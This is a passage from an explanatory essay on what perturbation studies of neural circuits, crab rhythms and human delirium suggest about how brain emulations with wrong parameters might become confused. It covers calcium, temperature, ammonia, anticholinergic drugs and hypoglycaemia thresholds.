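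For some parameter settings, silence and activity are both stable, and the network stays in whichever state it starts in. An emulated network of this kind could have correct parameters and still stay silent indefinitely because it started in the wrong state.

### Calcium in a simulated piece of rat cortex

Brunel's network is so simple that its behaviour might not carry over to real tissue. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) built a much more detailed model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in the area that processes touch on the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons of 55 anatomical types and about 37 million synapses.

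The team varied the concentration of calcium outside the cells, which affects how readily synapses release transmitter. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses differ in their sensitivity to calcium, so lowering it from 2.0 to 1.3 millimoles per litre (mM) shifted the ratio of excitation to inhibition by a factor of about 3.5 in favour of inhibition. Experiments on brain slices commonly use 2 mM, but the level in an awake animal is lower, and the team used 1.25 mM for many of its lifelike simulations.

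At high calcium the simulated neurons fired in synchronised bursts, and at low calcium they fired without synchrony. Near the transition, a drop of only about 0.15 mM greatly reduced the correlation between neurons. Markram and colleagues also recorded from real brain slices at high and low calcium and found activity resembling the simulated patterns.

The circuit was active on both sides of the transition, but it handled its inputs differently. At 2.0 mM calcium, stimulating as few as four of the fibres that carry signals from the thalamus, the relay for most sensory information, set off an all-or-nothing response that spread through the whole model. At 1.25 mM, the response stayed local and was larger for larger stimuli. Individual neurons were best at distinguishing stimuli at two nearby places when the circuit was close to the transition. At 1.0 mM, the neurons no longer produced certain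 precise sequences of spikes that had appeared at 1.25 mM.

This is the closest result to confusion in any of the circuit studies. At the lowest calcium levels, the neurons' responses distinguished less well between inputs, although the tissue was neither silent nor in a seizure-like state. This doesn't show whether a whole brain in that condition would be confused, because a piece of cortex this small does not pay attention to anything or know where it is.

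The team made five versions of the circuit from the data of five animals, and the transition occurred at slightly different calcium levels, from 1.23 to 1.31 mM. The versions responded much more alike when the team set each one's calcium level relative to its own transition. A default value that suits an average brain could therefore put a particular person's emulation on the wrong side of its transition.

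Small pieces of the circuit synchronised only at high calcium levels. The level needed fell steeply as the pieces grew, and stopped falling once they were roughly the size of the full circuit. A project that tested its settings only on small pieces of an emulation could therefore overestimate how much calcium the whole could have without synchronising.

### Temperature in the crab's stomach

Temperature is the best-studied way to disturb every part of a living circuit at once. Biologists describe its effect on a process with a number called Q10, the factor by which the process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If the rate is *R₀* at temperature *T₀*, then at temperature *T* it is:

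*R = R₀ × Q10^((T − T₀)/10)*

When the brain warms from 37 to 41 °C, as in a high fever, a process with a Q10 of 2 speeds up by a factor of 1.32 and one with a Q10 of 3 by a factor of 1.55. The second process is then about 18% faster relative to the first than it was at 37 °C, so a fever changes the relative timing of the brain's processes as well as their speed.

An emulation could inherit the same kind of error when its builders correct for temperature. Researchers often record from tissue at room temperature, so the builders would have to convert those rates to body temperature. If they used a Q10 of 2 for every rate, a channel whose true Q10 was 3 would run at only 54% of its proper speed after a conversion from 22 to 37 °C. This is an inference from the Q10 formula, and nobody has reported the error in an emulation.

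Eve Marder's laboratory has studied how temperature affects the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach, in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The ganglion keeps producing the pyloric rhythm after researchers remove it from the animal. In this rhythm, the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and the pyloric (PY) neurons fire in turn. The temperature of the crab's surroundings can vary between 8 and 24 °C within a summer day.

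Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, but each neuron still started and stopped firing at the same point in the cycle. The parts did not all change equally. The LP neuron's input conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through its membrane, had a Q10 of 1.56, so it doubled over this range. One stage of a potassium current had a Q10 of 3.78 and became about eight times faster.

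The circuit seems to manage this because some of the changes offset one another. That potassium current delays the LP neuron's firing after inhibition, another current called Ih hastens it, and both become stronger and faster with warmth. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, blocked Ih with caesium. The rhythm then sped up less with warming, with a Q10 of about 1.35 instead of 1.75, and at first it slowed down. Blocking this one current had changed how the circuit responded to warming, which shifts all of its components.

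Such compensation is not automatic. Tang and colleagues also took 1,270 model neurons that all fired in bursts at 23.5 °C and gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q10 of 2. Only 60.5% of the models kept bursting at every temperature tested between 7 and 23.5 °C and sped up steadily as they warmed. Others fired single spikes at some temperatures or slowed down with warming. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* uses a model of the whole pyloric circuit that needs values for 31 conductances and 24 Q10s. Sets of values that keep the pattern stable exist but are virtually impossible to find by chance, so the study used an optimisation procedure.

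The crab's tolerance is limited evidence for how well emulations would tolerate errors. Crabs have long lived with changing temperatures, so evolution has presumably selected circuits that can cope with them, but it has not selected human brains to cope with a bad formula for converting axon thickness into delay.

### How the rhythm breaks down

Above 23 °C the crab's rhythm begins to fail, usually becoming disordered in several ways before it stops. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) heated preparations in steps to 31 °C. In one of them the rhythm was normal at 19 °C. At 23 °C some spikes were missing, though the slow waves of voltage beneath them continued. At 27 °C the LP neuron fell silent for long stretches and then resumed firing in the pattern, while the other neurons kept firing throughout, and by 31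 °C the rhythm was gone.

Some other preparations switched back and forth between a normal rhythm and none. In others, the PY neurons fired continuously while the rest were nearly silent. A few kept a robust rhythm all the way to 31 °C. Animals that had lived in water at 7 °C for at least three weeks generally lost the rhythm sooner than animals from water at 19 °C, even though the two groups behaved alike at moderate temperatures. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, a study of two other crab species, also used an intermediate grade between regular and crashed rhythms.

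At some temperatures, the crab's circuit is active but disordered, and it can move in and out of order while the temperature stays constant. This loosely resembles the way delirium fluctuates, but delirium does so over hours, these recordings lasted five minutes each, and the crab's circuit has only a few kinds of neuron.

The failures can reverse. One preparation in the 2012 experiments crashed at 31 °C, recovered at 27 °C and crashed again in much the same way when returned to 31 °C, which counts against permanent heat damage as the explanation. The experiments do not show how often circuits recover, because Tang and colleagues used data only from preparations whose rhythm was robust again at 11 °C.

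Circuits that behave alike at moderate temperatures fail in different ways when heated. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace of the rhythm and heated them from 7 to 31 °C. They also built a model that could crash by either of two mechanisms, depending on its exact parameters at 11 °C. Versions of the model that behaved very similarly at 11 °C diverged greatly when heated. Rinberg and colleagues think this could explain the differences between real preparations.

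Good behaviour under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence that an emulation's parameters are right. Two emulations of the same person might pass the same tests and then respond quite differently to the same simulated fever or drug. Zanichelli and colleagues want verification to include responses to controlled perturbations as well as predictions of activity, and the crab results are a good reason to do so.

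Global disturbances can also add up. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed the ganglion in normal, acid and alkaline solutions. The three groups behaved similarly until close to failure, but the rhythm failed at lower temperatures in the acid and alkaline solutions. An emulation might therefore tolerate two errors separately but fail when they occur together, and tests of one error at a time would miss this.

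### Losing the neuromodulators

The crab's ganglion normally receives neuromodulators from other ganglia. *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators* (Haddad and Marder, 2018) reports that removing these inputs made the rhythm less stable as the temperature changed. After the inputs were removed, adding the neuropeptide proctolin on its own made the rhythm more robust, as did oxotremorine, a drug that activates one class of acetylcholine receptor. Serotonin made it less robust. Neuromodulators are therefore not protective in general, and restoring the wrong one could make a circuit less robust.

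The crab's stomach also has a slower chewing rhythm, and much smaller changes can stop it. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* reports that warming the stomatogastric ganglion by only a few degrees stops this rhythm because more current leaks out through the neurons' membranes. Extra neuromodulatory input restores it. In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, the rhythm failed when researchers heated only this ganglion and returned when they also warmed the ganglia upstream.

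A shift in the whole system was thus less harmful than the same shift in one part of it. Similarly, correcting an error in only some regions of an emulation could make matters worse. The crab is only a partial precedent, since the upstream ganglia seem to help by sending more neuromodulator, which an emulation without neuromodulators could not do.

Complete loss of these inputs affects closely comparable circuits differently in different species. In the crab, the pyloric rhythm slows and its phases shift. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (2002) reports that in the spiny lobster, the same operation stops the neurons from bursting and the network falls silent. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the wiring diagram alone, nor could anyone use the diagram alone to predict how an emulation would behave if its builders omitted the neuromodulators.

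Living circuits can also repair themselves. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal* describes six crab preparations after researchers cut off their neuromodulators. At 8 hours the rhythm had slowed and its phases had shifted, but by 24 hours it was stable again. In one preparation, the frequency returned to about 75% of its original value and the phases to within 90% of theirs. The neurons evidently adjusted their properties. An emulation could do the same only if its model included those slow adjustments, and even then it might settle into a stable but wrong pattern.

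### Models closer to encephalopathy

Some models address whole-brain disturbances more directly, usually by reproducing rhythms in the EEG. They tend to be "neural mass" models, which track the average activity of large populations instead of individual neurons. *Implementing the cellular mechanisms of synaptic transmission in a neural mass model* (Bhattacharya, 2013) simulated the loop between the thalamus and the cortex. Blocking the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, produced slow, synchronised activity. Markram and colleagues' detailed model behaved similarly. It had rhythms of about 1 cycle a second at settings where inhibition could not contain the activity, and 10 to 20 cycles a second where it could.

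A related model of the thalamus and cortex can imitate the passage from waking to anaesthesia and back. *A Comparison of Multiscale Permutation Entropy Measures in On-Line Depth of Anesthesia* changes only the model's modulatory inputs and keeps its wiring fixed. The researchers chose those inputs to produce the three states, however, so the model shows that a chemical shift could be enough but doesn't establish that this is what happens in patients.

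A low energy supply may also disturb neural circuits. *Network oscillations in a neural mass model induced by metabolic modulation* (Dehmelt and Machens, 2013) models a network in which intense firing uses up the available energy, which then limits how fast the neurons can fire. This produced oscillations across the network. The model concerns the start of epileptic seizures and is relevant to delirium only because a shortage affecting every cell led to a new rhythm instead of silence.

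These models make it hard to infer the cause of a slow rhythm. In Bhattacharya's model, the slow activity came from too little inhibition. Liver failure also slows the EEG, but Sørensen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Hepatic encephalopathy as a result of ammonia-induced increase in GABAergic tone*, attribute the resulting encephalopathy to too much inhibition, which they say also reduces the brain's energy use. If an emulation's activity slowed down, its builders would know something was wrong, but not whether to strengthen or weaken inhibition.

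## How a disturbance of the whole brain produces delirium

The many causes of delirium act on the brain in different ways, and it is still unsettled why they lead to such similar states. There is good evidence that most of these states involve a slowing of the EEG, and also good evidence for parts of the chain of events in particular illnesses.

### Awareness and the slowing of the EEG

In a healthy, awake adult, the EEG usually shows rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles a second over the back of the head and faster, weaker ones over the front, according to *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium*. In the 1940s the physicians George Engel and John Romano began recording EEGs from delirious patients, whose rhythms were slower. Engel and Romano (1959) argued in *Delirium, A Syndrome of Cerebral Insufficiency* that the brain as a whole can fail, much as a kidney or a heart can, and that delirium is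 the more reversible form of this failure.

Some of their evidence came from experiments. The EEG slowed measurably when they lowered the air pressure to the equivalent of an altitude of 12,000 feet, or when blood sugar fell below 60 milligrams per 100 millilitres, and it kept slowing as oxygen or sugar fell further. The slowing appeared before the subjects did any worse on mental tests, and well before the brain's total oxygen use had measurably dropped.

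When treatment corrected the underlying problem, patients' EEGs and awareness recovered together, sometimes quickly, as after glucose for low blood sugar or a transfusion for very severe anaemia. Patients with pernicious anaemia cannot absorb vitamin B12 and so make too few red blood cells. After treatment, their EEGs and mental state improved considerably earlier than their haemoglobin did, so their confusion must have had some cause other than a shortage of oxygen in the blood.

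How much the EEG rhythm had slowed mattered more than its absolute speed. A patient whose rhythm is normally 11 to 12 cycles a second can be moderately delirious at 8 to 9, and a doctor who saw only the recording made during the delirium would call it normal.

Engel and Romano went further and made slowing a requirement for delirium, which made their rule partly true by definition. They excluded most of the psychoses that cortisone can cause, because the EEG usually stays normal in them. They also excluded the effects of atropine, and suspected that delirium tremens, the severe form of alcohol withdrawal, did not fully qualify, since most patients with it have fast EEGs. The current diagnostic criteria do not mention the EEG, and doctors now diagnose delirium in both atropine poisoning and alcohol withdrawal. Under these criteria, slowing is common in delirium but not universal.

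Later research supports this weaker claim. Kimchi, Neelagiri and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical EEG slowing correlates with delirium severity and predicts poor clinical outcomes*, assessed hospital patients for delirium within an hour of an EEG and found more slowing in those with more severe delirium. All these patients were having an EEG because their mental state had changed, so the study is weaker evidence of how well slowing separates delirious patients from healthy people. One study in the review *Electroencephalography in delirium assessment* found slowing in patients after surgery before their delirium was noticeable. Another found that the slow waves receded and faster rhythms returned as delirium resolved.

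### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments that disturb only one thing are a better match for an emulation with a single wrong setting than patients in intensive care, who usually have several things wrong with them at once.

Engel's group tested the same people on different occasions with low oxygen, low blood sugar and alcohol. When the EEG had slowed by a comparable amount, all three impaired attention, memory and comprehension to essentially the same degree. But the subjects' behaviour, emotions and the content of their thoughts differed appreciably. If the same holds for emulations, measuring how confused an emulation was would not reveal what the confusion was like for it.

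Ammonia is the main suspected cause of delirium in liver failure. Researchers can study its milder effects by giving volunteers a mixture of amino acids that resembles digested blood, which raises their ammonia as the body breaks it down. *Abnormalities in the Polysomnographic, Adenosine and Metabolic Response to Sleep Deprivation* reports that the mixture made both healthy people and patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) sleepier and made large, slow waves more prominent in their waking EEGs. The healthy volunteers then slept longer and more deeply, but the patients seemed unable to turn their sleepiness into deep sleep.

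Atropine and scopolamine come closer to changing a single parameter, because they block one class of receptor, the muscarinic acetylcholine receptors, throughout the brain. During the Cold War, the US Army gave these drugs and a longer-acting one, BZ, to healthy soldiers who volunteered for tests at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. High doses made them delirious. They lost track of where they were, spoke incoherently, and saw or reached for things that were not there. The delirium usually passed within about a day after atropine or scopolamine but lasted several days after BZ.

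These men had intact wiring and an adequate supply of oxygen and glucose, so their cases are probably the best human evidence that changing one chemical signal throughout an otherwise healthy brain can cause delirium. An emulation that left out the effects of acetylcholine on muscarinic receptors would have roughly the same fault, but it would be present from the start and would not wear off. The match is not exact, because the drugs also speed up the heart, blur vision and reduce sweating, which may have added to the soldiers' confusion.

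Ketamine, an anaesthetic that mainly blocks one type of glutamate receptor, had a different effect. *Recent Advances in Preventing and Managing Postoperative Delirium* (Vlisides and Avidan, 2019) describes a trial in which patients received a placebo or one of two low doses of ketamine during surgery. Delirium was about as common with ketamine (19.5%) as without it (19.8%), but hallucinations and nightmares increased with the dose.

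| | Placebo | 0.5 mg/kg | 1.0 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations after surgery | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| Nightmares after surgery | 8% | 12% | 15% |

A brief chemical change in the whole brain can make experience stranger and more unpleasant without making delirium more common, so doctors who looked only for delirium would have missed this effect.

### Liver failure, step by step

Liver failure is one of the better understood causes of delirium. The body makes ammonia when it breaks down protein, and a healthy liver turns most of it into urea. If the liver fails, or if blood bypasses it, ammonia builds up in the blood and enters the brain. Sørensen and colleagues note that the brain takes up ammonia in proportion to its concentration in the blood, in both healthy people and patients.

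Inside the brain, star-shaped support cells called astrocytes take up the ammonia and combine it with glutamate to make glutamine. Many researchers now doubt the older explanation that glutamine disturbs the brain by drawing water into the astrocytes and making them swell, because patients with cirrhosis have only minimal changes in brain water during an episode of confusion, as Kerbert, Ballester and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of ammonia in chronic liver disease*. Swelling can still be a serious danger in sudden liver failure.

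Astrocytes also clear away the potassium that active neurons release, and this job may matter more. Experiments in awake mice showed that high ammonia quickly interferes with this clearance. Potassium then builds up outside the neurons and drives a transporter that carries sodium, potassium and chloride into them. The extra chloride weakens inhibition, because GABA mostly works by opening channels that let chloride through.

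The size of this effect follows from a standard formula for the voltage towards which an open chloride channel pulls a neuron at body temperature:

*E = −61.5 mV × log₁₀(chloride outside / chloride inside)*

Suppose the concentration is about 120 mM outside the neuron and 6 mM inside. Then *E* is −80 mV, and GABA pulls a neuron resting at −70 mV further from its firing threshold. If the concentration inside doubles to 12 mM, *E* becomes about −62 mV, and the same signal moves the resting neuron slightly towards its threshold. It may still make firing harder, because it tends to hold the neuron at −62 mV, but less effectively than before. The drug bumetanide, which blocks the transporter, strongly reduced the neurological symptoms in the mice.

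Sørensen and colleagues argue for nearly the opposite effect on inhibition. They propose that neurons turn much of the extra glutamine into the inhibitory transmitter GABA, which quietens the brain. They cite brain scans of patients with cirrhosis, which showed reduced oxygen use in every region during an episode of confusion and normal use afterwards. Drugs that counteract GABA's effects have also helped some patients. But glutamine is also the raw material for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, which weakens the argument. Experiments on brain slices suggest that GABA production depends on glutamine more than glutamate production does, but nobody knows whether that holds in a patient whose glutamine has been high for weeks.

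Both accounts may be partly right. *Neuroinflammation alters GABAergic neurotransmission in hyperammonemia and hepatic encephalopathy* describes rats with chronically high ammonia whose GABA signalling was stronger than normal in the cerebellum and weaker in the cortex. Researchers have since reported a similar pattern in patients. The mouse experiments also used a sudden rise in ammonia, whereas most patients with cirrhosis have had high levels for some time.

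Liver failure seems to increase inhibition in some parts of the brain and decrease it in others. A software error that multiplied the strength of every inhibitory synapse in an emulation by the same number would be more uniform, which complicates the comparison.

The next step, a slowing of the EEG, is better documented. The rhythm falls from the normal 8 to 13 cycles a second to below 4, usually starting at the front or centre of the head and spreading backwards, as *Hepatic Encephalopathy* describes. Large three-phase waves often appear. Doctors once considered them characteristic of liver failure, but they also occur in other metabolic illnesses. *Altered cognitive control network is related to psychometric and biochemical profiles* gives evidence that the slowing extends beyond the EEG. Patients' tremor is associated with slowed rhythms linking the cortex to the muscles, and a flickering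 light looks steady to them at a lower frequency than it does to healthy people.

*Disrupted Functional Connectivity of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Cirrhotic Patients* describes impaired attention as the earliest and most striking finding in cirrhosis. Tests can detect it in people who seem well.

Ammonia alone does not determine how confused a patient becomes. Kerbert and colleagues summarise an expert consensus that blood ammonia levels may not be useful for judging the severity of an episode. Inflammation makes the brain more sensitive to ammonia, and patients differ in how much disturbance they can tolerate. Kerbert and colleagues also caution that most of the work on mechanisms comes from cultured cells and animals.

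### General explanations

No one has established a single mechanism that explains all delirium. Bowman and colleagues count at least six hypotheses and describe them as complementary. They may well be, but complementary hypotheses are hard to test, because if a treatment aimed at one mechanism fails, defenders of that hypothesis can reply that a different mechanism was at work in those patients.

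**Energy shortage.** Neurons need a constant supply of oxygen and glucose, and many causes of delirium threaten it. For example, lung infections lower blood oxygen, and shock reduces blood flow to the brain (Bellelli, Brathwaite and Mazzola, *Delirium*, 2021). Scans also show that delirious patients' brains use glucose abnormally. But a less active brain needs less glucose, so low use may be a result of the disturbance rather than its cause.

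In liver failure, the brain's reduced energy use is probably a result of the disturbance rather than its cause. Sørensen and colleagues note that the blood leaving the brain in sudden liver failure still carries plenty of oxygen, and that blood flow continues to match the brain's reduced needs. However, a recent study of rats with damaged bile ducts, which Kerbert and colleagues cite, found low oxygen in the cortex, so this is not settled. The soldiers who took atropine are a clearer example of delirium without an energy shortage, since nothing had cut off their brains' fuel. If delirium always required an energy shortage, an emulation would be at risk only if its builders had simulated one, or the effects of one.

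**Inflammation.** After an infection or an operation, the immune system releases signalling proteins called cytokines. Some reach the brain, or act on it through the vagus nerve, and activate the brain's immune cells, which can disrupt synapses. Bowman and colleagues cite a study of older people with hip fractures in which those who became delirious after surgery had higher blood levels of two cytokines, interleukin-6 and interleukin-8. Researchers can rarely measure cytokines in the brain, so most of the evidence comes from blood.

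de Almeida, Kawai and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Diagnosing, Managing, and Preventing Pediatric Delirium*, raise another possibility. Very ill patients with severe inflammation often have poor blood flow to their organs as well, and that could be what harms the brain. Steroids, which suppress inflammation broadly, have not prevented delirium after surgery, according to Vlisides and Avidan. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, although a steroid might also come too late or miss the relevant part of the immune response.

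Delirium may involve too little acetylcholine and too much dopamine. The evidence on acetylcholine is fairly strong. *A Critical Reappraisal of Haloperidol for Delirium Management* (Jiang and Gunther, 2025) reports that drugs that block acetylcholine can bring on delirium or make it worse. Low oxygen impairs an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, so dopamine may accumulate in some of the same patients.

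The evidence that excess dopamine causes the confusion is much weaker. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, has been a standard drug for delirium for decades. Jiang and Gunther review four published trials that compared it with a placebo in intensive care. It did not reduce deaths or give patients more days free of delirium and coma in any of them. In one trial, patients given haloperidol were less agitated and had fewer intrusive memories afterwards. Dopamine may therefore contribute more to agitation than to the failure of attention, and a drug could calm a patient without relieving the confusion.

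The chemistry of delirium also differs by cause. In alcohol withdrawal, glutamate and noradrenaline are too high, and drugs that strengthen GABA help. In liver failure, Jiang and Gunther write, GABA is too high while dopamine and noradrenaline are too low, so the same drugs would make patients worse. Sørensen and colleagues mention a 1980 study in which the brains of patients with liver disease used more oxygen and glucose after successful treatment with bromocriptine. They call bromocriptine a dopamine antagonist, but it activates dopamine receptors, so the result fits a shortage of dopamine in these patients.

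**Loss of communication between brain regions.** The anaesthetist Robert Sanders proposed in 2011 that delirium occurs when connections between brain networks weaken too far, and that increased inhibition could weaken them. Researchers in this area usually call two regions connected when their activity rises and falls together. This coordination can change within minutes even though the wiring stays the same. Sanders's proposal explains how so many causes could lead to one syndrome, since anything that disturbs neurons across enough of the brain could disrupt coordination between regions.

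The psychiatrist José Maldonado's 2018 "systems integration failure" hypothesis is broader still. It combines inflammation, oxidative stress, ageing neurons, disturbed sleep rhythms, transmitter imbalances and poor sensory processing, all of which impair the brain's ability to integrate information. This is probably right as a description of a typical elderly patient in hospital, but the theory is difficult to disprove because almost any abnormality researchers find would fit it.

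### Connections during and before delirium

The best direct evidence for the network account comes from recordings during delirium. Vlisides and Avidan describe work by van Dellen and colleagues, who recorded 21-channel EEGs from patients after heart surgery. During delirium, activity in different regions was less closely related, and the apparent direction of signal flow had changed. A second study found that networks in patients with hypoactive (quiet) delirium were less integrated at the frequencies of the normal waking rhythm than those in people who were not delirious or people waking from anaesthesia. Hypoactive delirium therefore seems to involve more than the after-effects of an anaesthetic.

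These recordings cannot show whether poor communication causes the confusion. Slower rhythms could alter the measures of connection, or something else in a sick brain might cause both changes.

One way to get at the question of cause is to scan people before they become delirious. Taylor, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Preoperative Cholinergic Signatures Drive Segregated Brain Architecture in Postoperative Delirium*, analysed brain scans of 120 people over 65, taken before surgery. About a third of the scanned patients later became delirious. The team measured how widely each region's connections were spread between networks, using the participation coefficient. For a region with total connection strength *k*, of which *k₁*, *k₂* and so on go to the different networks, it is:

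*P = 1 − [(k₁/k)² + (k₂/k)² + …]*

*P* is 0 if all of a region's connections stay within one network, and rises towards 1 as they spread evenly over many networks. It averaged 0.39 in people who later became delirious and 0.41 in those who did not. If there were only two networks, regions with these values would have about 73% and 71% of their connections in one network.

The difference is small compared with the variation within each group, which was about 0.04 to 0.05. If those figures are standard deviations and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random patient who stayed clear-headed would score higher than a random patient from the other group only about 60% of the time. The measure could not predict much about an individual patient.

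Taylor and colleagues also examined two small clusters of cells that supply neuromodulators to the cortex. In patients who later became delirious, the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, was less closely coupled to the front of the brain, while the nucleus basalis, the main source of acetylcholine, was more closely coupled to areas further back. The nucleus basalis result seems to conflict with the idea that delirium comes from too little acetylcholine. The team suspects that the acetylcholine system had become overactive to compensate for early damage elsewhere.

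If so, the two findings may be compatible. A system already working unusually hard might have little capacity left when an operation or a drug makes further demands on it. This is speculative, because the scans measured coordinated changes in blood oxygen, not acetylcholine, and nobody was delirious during them.

### Why attention fails early

Engel and Romano thought the systems for holding and directing attention were particularly vulnerable, but they could not say why. A partial explanation is that attention depends heavily on acetylcholine and noradrenaline, and many causes of delirium disturb one or both.

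Another possible answer is that attention needs many regions to work together. Suppose a simple task uses two links between regions and a demanding one uses 20. Each link works 99% of the time, and a task fails if any of its links fails. The simple task then succeeds 98% of the time and the demanding one 82%. If a disturbance reduces every link to 95%, the simple task still succeeds 90% of the time, but the demanding one only 36%. These numbers are invented and the brain has backup routes, so the example only illustrates how a small, uniform disturbance could affect some abilities far more than others. Similarly, a slight error in every connection of an emulation might disrupt sustained thought but leave reflexes and familiar phrases intact.

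Part of the pattern may also come from how doctors test patients. Engel and Romano recommended asking patients to subtract 7 from 100 repeatedly, which requires concentration, memory and arithmetic at once. A patient who cannot pay attention will do badly on almost any such test, whatever else is wrong. Inattention is also part of the definition of delirium, so doctors would not diagnose delirium without it.

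### Why the state comes and goes

Engel and Romano wrote in one passage that awareness can vary with the severity of the metabolic disturbance, and in another that most fluctuation comes from the patient's surroundings and state of mind and is unrelated to metabolism. For example, patients often seem to become delirious suddenly at night, when they can no longer see the surroundings and familiar people that helped them stay oriented. A careful examination earlier in the day would usually have shown that they were already delirious.

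The two explanations probably apply to different things, since the underlying impairment may follow the illness while how disturbed a patient appears depends more on light, company and fear. In liver failure, Sørensen and colleagues connect the fluctuation to the rise and fall of ammonia in the blood. Other patients fluctuate because a sedative wears off, a fever breaks or they miss a night's sleep.

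According to Taylor and colleagues, the network account predicts that delirium begins when connectivity falls below a critical level. A patient close to that level could move in and out of delirium because of changes too small to affect someone well above it. The crab's stomach circuit sometimes behaved somewhat like this, but no one has shown that delirious patients fluctuate for this reason.

If surroundings or small internal changes can be enough to bring on confusion, an emulation with a fixed error need not be confused all the time. It might be lucid during a test in a quiet, well-lit simulated room and confused an hour later, even if none of its parameters had changed.

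### Why the same illness affects people differently

A urinary infection that would only make a healthy 40-year-old uncomfortable can make a frail 85-year-old delirious. The usual explanation, as Bellelli and colleagues describe it, is that the more vulnerable a person already is, the smaller the trigger needs to be. Dementia, frailty, poor eyesight and severe illness are among the most consistent risk factors. Larger triggers also cause delirium more often. Among older adults, it follows 15 to 25% of major planned operations but about 50% of high-risk procedures such as hip-fracture repair.

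A threshold makes the idea concrete. Let *B* be how well a person's brain functions when healthy, *D* the amount by which an illness reduces it, and *C* the level needed for coherent thought. The person becomes delirious when:

*B − D < C*

If the threshold *C* is 6 and an illness reduces function by 3, someone who starts at 10 falls to 7 and stays lucid, while someone who starts at 8 falls to 5 and becomes delirious. Both were above the threshold before the illness and might have seemed equally well.

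Hidden vulnerability of this kind seems to exist. Engel and Romano observed that patients who had lost some brain tissue became delirious more easily, even when they had compensated so well that nobody had noticed the loss. Taylor and colleagues found no difference in cognition before surgery between patients who later became delirious and those who did not. An emulation of an elderly person would presumably inherit any such weakness from the scanned brain.

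A sign that a brain is vulnerable to delirium can also be mistaken for a cause. Under deep anaesthesia the EEG sometimes goes nearly flat for short periods, and patients who spend longer in this state are more likely to be delirious afterwards. This suggested that anaesthetists could prevent delirium by watching the EEG and giving less anaesthetic. Vlisides and Avidan describe a trial of this approach in more than 1,200 patients. Those whose anaesthetists used the EEG spent 46% less time with a nearly flat recording, but 26% of them became delirious, compared with 23% of the others. Some earlier trials had found a benefit, and the pooled result of four trials favoured the approach but could have been due to chance. In the trial with the largest reduction, delirium was only a secondary outcome. A nearly flat EEG may therefore be mainly a sign that a brain is fragile and reacts strongly to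 an ordinary dose of anaesthetic.

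## How wide the range of confusion is between normal function and coma

Coma is the closest thing in medicine to a clean failure, though most comatose brains still have some electrical activity. The wider the range of severity between disturbances that leave a brain working normally and those that cause coma, the more disturbances would leave it confused.

Suppose that *n* is the normal level of something the brain depends on, such as blood sugar. Thinking fails when it falls to *c*, and the person loses consciousness when it falls to *k*. There are two simple ways to express the width of the confused range:

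*share of the normal value = (c − k) / n*

*share of the way to coma = (c − k) / (n − k)*

The first measure is easy to understand, but it makes little sense for temperature, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A range of 4.6 degrees is 12% of normal body temperature in Celsius but 1.5% in kelvins. The second measure gives the same answer on both scales.

### Low blood sugar

The best measurements come from "stepped clamps", in which researchers infuse insulin at a constant rate and adjust a glucose drip to hold blood sugar at one level after another. In *Hierarchy of glycemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone secretion, symptoms, and cerebral dysfunction*, Mitrakou, Ryan and colleagues (1991) used this method to lower the blood sugar of ten healthy volunteers from 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) to 42. Adrenaline began to rise at 68 mg/dl, bodily symptoms such as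 sweating and trembling began at 58, and scores on cognitive tests began to worsen at 49.

Other clamp studies do not always show this order. *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia* (Verhulst, Fabricius and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 63 of them, 25 of which had data on symptoms. In people without diabetes, bodily symptoms and mental ones such as drowsiness and confusion both began at about 61 mg/dl. Participants reported these symptoms themselves, though, and a person may feel slightly foggy before a test can detect it.

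Researchers stop a clamp before volunteers pass out, so the figures for coma come from emergencies. Cryer (2007), in *Hypoglycemia, functional brain failure, and brain death*, writes that coma can occur at 41 to 49 mg/dl as well as at lower levels. *Severe hypoglycemic coma with radiological evidence of hypoglycemic encephalopathy*, a case report from 2026, states that coma frequently occurs below 30 mg/dl. Among 102 diabetic patients who fell into a coma, the median lowest glucose level was 32 mg/dl, but half of them were over 72 and many had other illnesses.

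Healthy people can tolerate much lower blood sugar than these cases suggest. Osorio, Arafah and colleagues briefly lowered the blood sugar of 17 people to an average of 30 mg/dl (*Plasma glucose alone does not predict neurologic dysfunction in hypoglycemic nondiabetic subjects*, 1999). All stayed fully conscious. Their attention was very slightly impaired, only three had trouble with memory, and five still had a normal EEG.

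If thinking fails at 49 mg/dl and coma begins at 30, the confused range is 19 mg/dl wide, or 21% of a normal level of 90. This width depends heavily on the coma threshold. With Cryer's threshold of 41 mg/dl, the range would shrink to 9% of normal. *Abnormally low Bispectral index and severe hypoglycemia* gives a threshold of 1 millimole per litre (18 mg/dl), with drowsiness between 18 and 36 mg/dl, which would widen the range to 34% of normal.

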